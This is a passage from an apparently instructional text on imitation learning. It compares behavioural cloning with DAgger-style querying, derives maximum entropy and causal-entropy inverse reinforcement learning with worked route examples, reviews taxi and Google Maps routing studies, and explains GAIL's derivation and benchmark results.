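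This does not contradict the T²ε bound. The older analysis combined that bound with a worst-case estimate that ε is about log|Π|/n. Each is tight on its own, but the two worst cases cannot occur together. An error rate that high requires the learner to be wrong throughout a few runs, whereas reaching T²ε requires single mistakes scattered over many runs. If the learner chooses among 1,000 policies after seeing 1,000 runs with T = 100, then, ignoring constants, the old bound is 69 bad steps per run and the new one is 0.69, the same as DAgger's with u = 1.

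Foster and colleagues also proved that querying cannot do better in general. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, in which every method, with or without queries, falls short by at least a constant times T/n.

Their result for cloning assumes that Π contains the demonstrator's policy (*realizability*), that the demonstrator is deterministic, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. Without shared parameters, log|Π| would grow with T. The log loss matters mainly when training is imperfect. A learner that fits the demonstrations exactly gets a similar guarantee with the 0-1 loss, but if the fit is off by a small amount, the 0-1 guarantee worsens T times as much as the log-loss guarantee.

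If the demonstrator acts at random, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n and the number of runs needed can again grow with T², even when the learner can query the demonstrator.

The paper's experiments varied the horizon and measured how far clones fell short of their demonstrators. Increasing the horizon from 50 to 500 did not make the clones noticeably worse on a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider. Performance fell with length in a bracket-completion task and, slightly, in a small driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer, and a rough measure of the complexity of the demonstrator's network rose in both tasks. Each clone had the same network design as its demonstrator, which guaranteed realizability. None of these experiments ran DAgger, so they support the claim about the horizon but do not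 test whether querying the demonstrator would have helped.

Foster and colleagues still expect querying to help in some problems, and they give four examples. If a learner trains a separate policy for every step, DAgger's guarantee is better by a factor of R/u. In a second example, the demonstrator's first action is random and very hard to imitate, but the next action can repair any mistake. A clone has to learn the first action, while DAgger's learner can get it wrong and learn the repair. Querying can also help if the demonstrator reports how good each action would be, or if the learner can deliberately visit a state that reveals what the demonstrator would do elsewhere, but plain DAgger takes advantage of neither. Foster and colleagues call some of these examples "somewhat contrived", but later work has found more general reasons to query.

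### Where querying still pays

One reason is that Foster and colleagues count whole runs, in which the demonstrator labels every state. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their version of DAgger asks for one label per practice run and updates the policy immediately, so each answer can influence which state comes up next. With N labels, its shortfall is at most about uT · log|Π| / N, compared with a bound of about RT · log|Π| / N for cloning from N recorded pairs. With R = 100 and u = 1, querying has the better guarantee as long as one answer takes much less effort than recording 100 pairs.

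This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' lower bound because the method uses as many practice runs as labels, and Li and Zhang count only the labels. They tested the method on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them, it matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

Starting from demonstrations and then querying the demonstrator can work better than either approach alone. Li and Zhang show this with a task in which the demonstrator walks along a cliff edge and sometimes steps down to a safe slope. A wrong move on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area that the demonstrator never enters, so a clone cannot leave it. A learner that relies only on queries sees little of the edge, because its early policies soon fall off the cliff. In their simulation, a learner given 800 recorded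 pairs and then queries learned much faster than one using either source alone, for the same total effort from the demonstrator. It learned to stay on the edge from the recordings and to leave the rest area from a few queries.

Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, for example when a small network imitates a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the horizon then matters again. Even if some policy in Π comes close to the demonstrator, log-loss cloning can return one whose error, measured as a squared distance between distributions over whole runs, is larger by a factor of T. They also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this factor in the worst case, even with the losses that querying methods use. Asking for more labels and fitting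 them in the usual way therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

Changing what the learner has to represent can help more. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy, because it doesn't have to encode arbitrary choices between equally good actions. The paper's algorithm, OVI, works through the run one step at a time. It samples states that the learner reaches, asks for the demonstrator's action in each, and looks for the value function under which the demonstrator's choices have the largest advantage over the learner's. It then shifts the learner towards actions with high values under that function, and alternates between these two updates.

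Viano and colleagues proved that OVI succeeds whenever the learner can represent the value function, and that no method can do so efficiently under that condition alone without querying the demonstrator. In four simulated control tasks, the demonstrator's network had 64 units per layer and the learners' had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the network shrank, while OVI still did well with 2. This suggests that DAgger by itself does not make up for a learner that is too small. However, OVI's guarantee depends more heavily on the horizon than DAgger's, so it is not always the stronger of the two.

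Querying also helps when the demonstrator makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator that takes a corrupted action with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to match the demonstrator without the errors. The paper proves that learning from recordings of T-step runs can require a number of runs that grows as (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, because the chance of recording a run with no errors shrinks exponentially with its length. At T = 100, this factor is about 2.7 for η = 0.01 and about 38,000 for η = 0.1. With queries, the number of runs grows only polynomially. The learner chooses the actions during the run, so a wrong answer from the demonstrator spoils one label but doesn't change what happens next in the run.

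The case for cloning is weaker when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the learner matching the demonstrator's distribution over runs, which a learner cannot do when the demonstrator is deterministic and actions are continuous.

Foster and colleagues removed the general argument that long runs require querying, but more specific arguments for it remain. The case for querying is strongest when single labels are easy to obtain, the demonstrator makes random slips or the actions are continuous. Querying can also help when the demonstrator has information the learner lacks. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) tested DAgger with three demonstrators on an assignment problem and found meaningful gains over cloning mainly with the one that had full information about the future. The gains with the other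 two were small.

### When the demonstrator is a person

The proofs assume that the demonstrator chooses the same action in a given state whether or not they are in control. A planner does this easily, but people steer partly by watching the effects of their actions. A driver who turns the joystick too far sees the kart swing round and eases off. If the learner is controlling the kart, the driver doesn't get this feedback and may keep turning further because the kart doesn't respond. Li and Zhang note that labels people add afterwards can also be inconsistent.

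When control passes back and forth at random between the demonstrator and the learned policy, as the β schedule requires, the machine can start to oscillate. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), this makes it hard for people to give useful corrections.

DAgger can also be dangerous outside a simulator, because it has to run its early policies. Starting from a good cloned policy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the learner still has to reach the states where it does badly.

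HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, addresses both problems by letting the person choose when to take control and give corrections while actually driving. The learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Li and Zhang add that a short stretch of driving may take less effort than giving a separate answer for each state in it.

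However, the person has to watch continuously and react in time. The data also differ from those in DAgger's proof, which requires labels for the states the learner reaches without help. If the person always steps in early, the learner gets no training data from the states it would have reached next. This does little harm while someone is supervising, but it matters once the policy runs alone. It is sensible to count how often the person still intervenes, and to test the policy without help in a simulator before relying on it.

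In other methods, the machine determines when to request help. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues proposed in 2021, does so when a state looks unfamiliar or risky, and limits how much of the person's time it uses. The person does not have to watch constantly, but the method depends on the machine detecting when it needs help.

More recent variants let the person correct the robot without taking over control. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes systems in which the person adds a correction to the robot's own action and feels the robot's forces through the controls. The robot's policy keeps running, so the states stay close to those it would reach on its own. But the person has to adapt to whatever the policy is doing. The paper therefore proposes returning to offline demonstrations and adding calibrated noise to them, so that the policy adapts to the person instead.

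## Inferring a reward with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Cloning and DAgger produce a policy without identifying what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. GAIL and AIRL build on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes that the demonstrator usually picks good trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones. Under that assumption, inferring a reward becomes the statistical problem of finding the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

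### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a driver never falls off the kart track. This driving is optimal under a reward of −1 per fall, −10 per fall, or zero everywhere. It is also optimal under a reward of 1 for every action the driver would take and 0 for every other action, which only restates the policy. More recordings would not show which reward is correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about the optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

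In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and linear programming can find the answer efficiently. But the rule works best when the demonstrator is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues point out, about a later margin-based method, that if the demonstrator is imperfect, there may be no reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

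### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by giving up on finding the true reward. They describe each state by k features, each a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. A policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the list of discounted feature totals that the policy produces. If the learner's totals equal the demonstrator's, their returns are equal too, whatever the weights are. If the two lists are within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner therefore needs to match only k totals, whereas the occupancy measure has an entry for every pair of state and action.

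Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, runs reinforcement learning with those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. The learner then picks one policy from the collection at random for each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average totals match the demonstrator's.

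They also proved how many demonstrated trajectories are enough. With five features, an allowed shortfall of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 5,300. This worst-case number grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of features.

The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of those features, the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation. But if the list leaves out pedestrians, a learner can match the driver on every listed feature and still hit more people than the driver does.

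Different policies can also match the same totals. Suppose three routes to work take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and a driver's trips average 17 minutes. A learner could match that average by taking the 10-minute route on 65% of trips and the 30-minute route on the rest, or by taking the 10-minute route on 30% of trips and the 20-minute route on the rest. Each option rules out one route, which the average does not justify.

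### A probability for every trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P log P, is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. Maximizing it avoids adding preferences that the data do not support. For the three routes, the resulting probabilities are about 49.5%, 31% and 19.5%.

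The general answer follows from a short calculation. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a trajectory ζ. We want to maximise the entropy while keeping the average of f(ζ) equal to the demonstrator's average, so we attach a multiplier θ to each feature constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) + a constant, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

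where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. In the example of the three routes, θ is about −0.047 per minute, so ten extra minutes make a route 0.63 times as likely.

If two routes have rewards 2 and 1, the driver chooses the first with probability e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Conversely, if we observe the driver taking the first route on 73 trips out of 100, we infer a difference in reward of log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true value of 1.

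Only the difference can be recovered, because rewards of 12 and 11 would produce the same choices. The scale also matters here, because rewards of 20 and 10 would make the driver choose the better route more than 99.99% of the time. We can therefore infer how much the difference matters to the driver from how often they take the worse route. With 100 trips the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 1.44. If the driver took the first route every time, the estimate would be infinite, so in practice a penalty on large weights keeps it finite.

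The model assumes that departures from the best route are random, and rarer the more they reduce the reward. People also make systematic mistakes, which would be wrongly inferred as preferences.

Some earlier methods assigned probabilities to individual actions instead of whole trajectories, based on the best reward available after each action. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The first junction offers two equally good options, so the action-based model assigns 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two. On the return trip, the routes divide at different junctions, so the percentages change although the routes are the same. Maximum entropy IRL assigns each route a probability of one third in both directions.

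### How the reward is updated

To fit θ, we maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The log probability of one demonstrated trajectory is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term is f(ζ), the trajectory's own feature totals. The derivative of the second is

∇ log Z(θ) = Σ f(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the average feature totals that the model predicts. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

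demonstrator's feature totals − model's expected feature totals.

If the demonstrator spends more time on motorways than the model predicts, the update raises the reward for motorways. The gradient is zero when the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, with a single policy instead of a random mixture of policies.

For the two routes, we can fix the second route's reward at 0 and start our estimate of the first route's reward at 0. The model then predicts that the driver takes the first route half the time. The recorded share is 0.73, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. With a step size of 1, the estimate moves to 0.23, then 0.40, then 0.53, and settles at 0.99. When each action has a single possible outcome, the log probability has no local peaks lower than the highest one, so small enough steps lead to the best fit from any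 starting point.

### When outcomes are random

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues accounted for actions with random outcomes by multiplying each trajectory's exponential weight by the probabilities of its outcomes. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the approximation goes wrong elsewhere. In their example, a safe route always reaches a goal with reward 1. A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a place with reward −100. Ignoring discounting, the approximation gives the safe route a weight of e¹, the successful shortcut 0.5e¹ and the failed shortcut 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰. The last weight is practically zero, as if the driver could choose whether the shortcut succeeds. The model therefore predicts that the driver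 takes the shortcut a third of the time, although its expected reward is −49.5. If we fit this model to a driver who sensibly avoids the shortcut, we can wrongly infer that the driver dislikes that road.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by making each action depend only on what has already happened. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in the choice of action, given the states and actions up to that point. Maximising it leads to a policy defined by three equations:

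- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)]
- V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing with the same policy, with a bonus for keeping later choices random. V is a "soft" maximum of the values of all the available actions. For two actions worth 2 and 1, V is 2.31, a little above the larger value, and the policy picks the better action with probability exp(2 − 2.31) ≈ 0.73, as before. For the shortcut, Q averages over the two outcomes before the exponential is applied. The shortcut is then worth −49.5 and the alternative 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut drops to about 10⁻²². When outcomes are certain, the causal version and the 2008 version are identical.

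The 2010 paper also proved that the causal model has the smallest worst-case log loss in predicting actions, among predictors given the dynamics and the demonstrator's feature totals. In one test, the demonstrations were five deliberately imperfect 100-step attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. The simulator was linear and the cost quadratic, so exact solutions were possible. A margin-based method learned a poor controller, because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. The best controller under the causal model's cost function was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better.

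Economists use almost the same mathematics to study choices that unfold over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes maximum causal entropy IRL as "nearly isomorphic" to a standard family of econometric models. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), transport researchers use the same equations under the name "recursive logit".

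### The full procedure and its cost

1. Choose the features and a first guess for the weights θ, such as zero.
2. Work backwards from the end of the run with the three equations to find the policy for the current reward.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to calculate how often this policy visits each state, and from that its expected feature totals.
4. Subtract these totals from the demonstrator's.
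5. Move θ a small step in the direction of the difference.
6. Return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. The update then compares the average gradient of the network's output on the demonstrator's data with its average on the model's data. Gleave and Toyer note that the original argument from feature matching no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

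Steps 2 and 3 take the most computation because they solve a complete planning problem for a reward that the next update will replace. This is manageable for one of Abbeel and Ng's test environments, a 128 by 128 grid with only 16,384 states. But the road network that Ziebart and colleagues used has 900,000 transitions between road segments, and each destination needs its own solution. A backward pass of 100 steps over the full network would involve 90 million calculations for one destination. With about 1,850 training trips to different destinations, a single update would take about 170 billion calculations. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the work by considering only a smaller set of reasonably good routes.

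The exact procedure is impossible for the kart, because nobody can list all the possible screen images and the learner has no formula for the dynamics. The learner would have to replace step 2 with reinforcement learning by trial and error. If that took 100,000 steps of practice each time, or five and a half hours of driving, 200 updates of the reward would take about 46 days. Exact maximum entropy IRL therefore suits environments that are small, or that have a good model and a fast planner.

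Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, keeps one policy throughout and gives it a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, rather than solving the problem in full each time. Because this policy is not exactly the one the current reward implies, the method reweights the policy's trajectories when estimating the model's feature totals. GAIL and AIRL also alternate between training the reward and training the policy.

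### Taxi routes and Google Maps

Route planning avoids much of this difficulty because the map gives the dynamics, each turn has a predictable result, and fast algorithms exist for finding the best route.

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. After removing short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. They described each route by 22 features. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end.

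| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Any learned reward did better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The advantage of maximum entropy over the action-based model was statistically significant but only about two percentage points on the stricter measure. The maximum entropy model also gives probabilities, so one can use it to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

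*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, training on 110 million recorded routes. Learning a reward was more practical than learning a policy because a single reward per road segment works for every destination, while a policy would have to give different directions for each one. Google can calculate these rewards in advance and use an ordinary route search to answer each request.

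To make training practical, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and merged road segments where the driver has no choice to make. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), also changes the planner. It uses the maximum entropy model for the first few steps away from the demonstrated route, then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. With ten such steps, RHIP trained 70% faster than standard maximum entropy IRL and chose slightly better routes.

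RHIP also avoids a numerical problem caused by loops. Z(θ) includes routes that repeat loops, and if the penalty for driving is too small, their combined weight is infinite. With a single loop whose reward is −0.5, each extra lap multiplies the weight by 0.61, so the sum is finite. With two such loops at the same junction, each extra lap can take either one, so the combined weight is multiplied by 1.21 and the sum grows without limit.

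The final training run took 1.4 GPU-years on a large cluster. The share of driving routes that exactly matched the traveller's rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 15.9%. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and scooters, tested only in selected cities, the relative improvement was 24.1%.

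Most of the gain came from using a more flexible reward. In the nine test cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes exactly, and standard maximum entropy IRL with a simple weighted sum matched 45.2%. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustable reward for every road segment raised the match rate to 50.1%. Replacing the standard algorithm with RHIP raised it to 50.3%. The paper used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.122).

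Barnes and colleagues accept that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. People drove through anyway, and the model learned a high reward for that segment, which compensated for the map error. This improves the directions, but someone reading the reward could mistake it for a preference for the gated road. The data came from people using the app's navigation, so some of the recorded routes presumably also reflect the app's earlier suggestions.

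Newer work builds on this method. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zhao and Liang that used AIRL to learn how route preferences depend on context. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats fraudsters as the demonstrators. It estimates feature totals from samples and alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

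Predicting today's routes is easier than predicting what drivers will do when a road closes or a toll rises. Tran and colleagues find good evidence that these methods can plan across large networks and learn rewards that vary with context, but little evidence from real interventions or from applying a learned reward to another network. In the Google Maps study, rewards learned in one region predicted routes less well in others. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as a difference in local preferences, but accuracy would also drop if the rewards were compensating for local errors in the map.

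## Matching the demonstrator with a classifier: GAIL

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) spends most of its computation finding the best policy for each provisional reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids this by training a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. It also trains the learner to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon derived the method from a theorem that inferring a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as directly matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

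### From a cost to an occupancy measure

The theorem is stated in costs. It starts from maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for a cost c that makes the demonstrator cheap and every other policy expensive:

max over c of [ min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_demo[c] − ψ(c) ].

E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost of policy π, H(π) is its causal entropy, and ψ(c) is a penalty on the cost function, called a regulariser. Without the penalty, c would overfit a finite set of demonstrations because it can take any value at any state-action pair. Once IRL has found c, reinforcement learning finds the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π).

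The first step of the proof replaces policies with occupancy measures. The total cost of a policy is Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a), and each valid ρ belongs to exactly one policy, so nothing is lost. Writing ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the objective becomes

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) · c(s, a),

and IRL maximises over c the minimum of L over ρ.

The second step swaps the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed cost, L is strictly convex in ρ, so it has only one minimum. For a fixed ρ, L is concave in c. With finitely many states and actions, the valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set. Under these conditions the order of the maximum and minimum makes no difference, and L has a saddle point. IRL finds the cost at the saddle point, and reinforcement learning on that cost finds the occupancy measure there. It can't produce any other policy because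 L has only one minimum for that cost.

After the swap, the cost appears only in the inner maximum,

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) = max over c of [ Σ (ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) · c(s, a) − ψ(c) ].

Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. Here it measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

We can solve this problem without first finding the optimal cost. The regularizer ψ helps prevent overfitting, and our choice of ψ also determines what counts as close to the demonstrator.

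### What each regulariser measures

Without a regulariser, ψ is constant. If ρ and ρ_E differ at even one pair, the cost at that pair can grow without limit, and ψ* is infinite. The learner must therefore match the demonstrator exactly. This is useless in practice, because a few recorded laps contain a tiny fraction of the screen images that a kart driver might see. The estimated ρ_E is zero for all the others, so a learner that matched it exactly could never reach them.

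If ψ is zero for costs in some chosen class and infinite for all others, ψ* is the largest amount by which the learner's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's under any cost in the class. Suppose the class contains the weighted sums of features whose weights form a vector of length at most 1. Then ψ* is the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's lists of feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng's method reduces. If the weights are instead non-negative and add up to 1, ψ* is the learner's excess on its worst single feature, and minimizing it gives a later apprenticeship method by Syed and Schapire. These methods work in large environments, but they imitate reliably only if the class contains a cost that explains the demonstrator's behaviour well.

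Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost and still works with limited data. Theirs is infinite unless the cost is negative everywhere. Otherwise it is the average, over the demonstrator's pairs, of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ).

This is smallest at c = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. It rises steeply as the cost approaches zero and more gradually as the cost becomes very negative. To see what it leads to, put g into the formula for ψ*. The terms for one pair of state and action simplify to ρ · c + ρ_E · log(1 − eᶜ). Since c is negative, we can write it as log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1, and the terms become

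ρ · log(1 − D) + ρ_E · log D.

The sum of this expression over all pairs is the standard training objective of a classifier, where D is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. So ψ* is the score of the best possible classifier, and the learner minimises it by making its own pairs hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

For any given pair, the best D is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ). With that D, the score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, apart from constants. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q), measures how poorly a distribution q describes data from p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the midpoint of p and q. It is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if p and q do not overlap, and 0 if and only if they are identical, so GAIL can in principle imitate a demonstrator exactly without a list of features.

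### The training loop

1. Collect the demonstrations, and start with a random policy and a random discriminator, usually both neural networks.
2. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
3. Adjust the discriminator a little, so that D rises on the demonstrator's pairs and falls on the learner's.
4. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D).
5. Improve the policy a little under these rewards by reinforcement learning.
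6. Return to step 2.

The original paper labels the classes the other way round, so its D is the probability that a pair came from the learner.

The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would change the discriminator's output. A policy has no such gradient, because its actions affect later states through unknown dynamics. GAIL therefore uses reinforcement learning, which improves the policy by testing actions and observing the rewards that follow. For step 5, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy so that a noisy estimate does not ruin it.

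The table works through a tiny example with three pairs of state and action and the best possible discriminator.

| Pair | Learner's frequency | Demonstrator's frequency | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The learner visits pair A too often and pair B too rarely, and the rewards push it from A towards B. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.05. If the learner overshoots and visits B with frequency 0.5, the best D for B drops to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and its reward to 0.47, which is less than the reward for C. The discriminator therefore has to keep changing with the policy. When the frequencies match, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every pair, so the final discriminator cannot serve as a lasting reward.

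### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three were classic control tasks with few variables: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In the other five, a body has to move forward. The hardest is Humanoid, with 376 numbers in the state and 17 in the action. The demonstrators were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. The datasets had 1 to 10 trajectories for the classic tasks, 4 to 25 for most of the others, and 80 to 240 for Humanoid, with about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory.

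The baselines were behavioural cloning and the two apprenticeship methods with linear cost functions. All four methods trained policy networks of the same size, and GAIL and the apprenticeship methods used the same amount of interaction with the environment.

| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
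| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, GAIL scored at least 70% in almost every test. On Humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every dataset, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 trajectories. The apprenticeship methods reached about half the demonstrator's score on Humanoid and did worse than random actions on Ant, which fits the theoretical concern about narrow classes of cost functions.

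Cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, where GAIL with four trajectories scored worse than a random policy on average. Adding a small entropy bonus improved GAIL's score there to −32.4, still well behind cloning. On the five locomotion tasks, each score seems to come from a single trained policy, so the table does not show how much results vary between training runs.

The recordings were also deliberately sparse. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated this set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They say that keeping only every twentieth step makes the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories.

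### Why one demonstration can be enough

Surprisingly, 200 recorded pairs are enough to learn a gait that lasts 1,000 steps. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for tasks like Hopper, where a one-legged robot that makes a wrong move falls over and cannot get up. Suppose that at step 10 the robot is in a posture that no demonstration contains. A clone has no data for that posture and has to guess. A learner that matches state frequencies can also use the later steps, because the demonstrator was still upright from step 11 onward. The learner can match those frequencies only if it stays upright at step 10, so the later steps determine the right action even in an unrecorded state.

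They prove that in a simplified version of such tasks, a learner that minimises the total difference in frequencies loses at most about one step's worth of reward, however long the run. The proof assumes finitely many states and known dynamics. In their experiments on Hopper with one demonstrated trajectory, lengthening the run from 100 to 2,000 steps increased cloning's shortfall from about 3 to 6,241, while that of the frequency-matching method stayed between −32 and 33.

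The argument fails when later states do not depend on earlier actions. In the worst case that Xu and colleagues construct, every state leads only to itself, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

Other theory is less favourable to adversarial methods. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how the known guarantees scale with the allowed shortfall ε. If the demonstrator is deterministic, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning requires a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε and no practice runs. General guarantees for adversarial methods require both demonstrations and practice runs in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times as many of each. Zhou and colleagues reduce both to 1/ε, even for random demonstrators, by penalising large rewards and keeping the policy close to a reference policy. However,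 their guarantee applies to the objective with those penalties, not to ordinary imitation.

These rates leave out the size of the problem. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares bounds in which the number of demonstrations needed for cloning depends on how many policies the learner could represent, while the number needed for the adversarial method depends on how many rewards it could represent. Adversarial imitation can therefore need fewer demonstrations if a simple reward explains a complicated policy.

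### The cost in practice runs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. For Hopper, Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, a total of 25 million, to imitate as few as 200 recorded pairs. Humanoid took 75 million steps. At the kart's five steps a second, 25 million steps would take 58 days of continuous driving. The demonstrations replaced the reward function but did not make learning faster. Ho and Ermon note that GAIL needed about as much practice as TRPO had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

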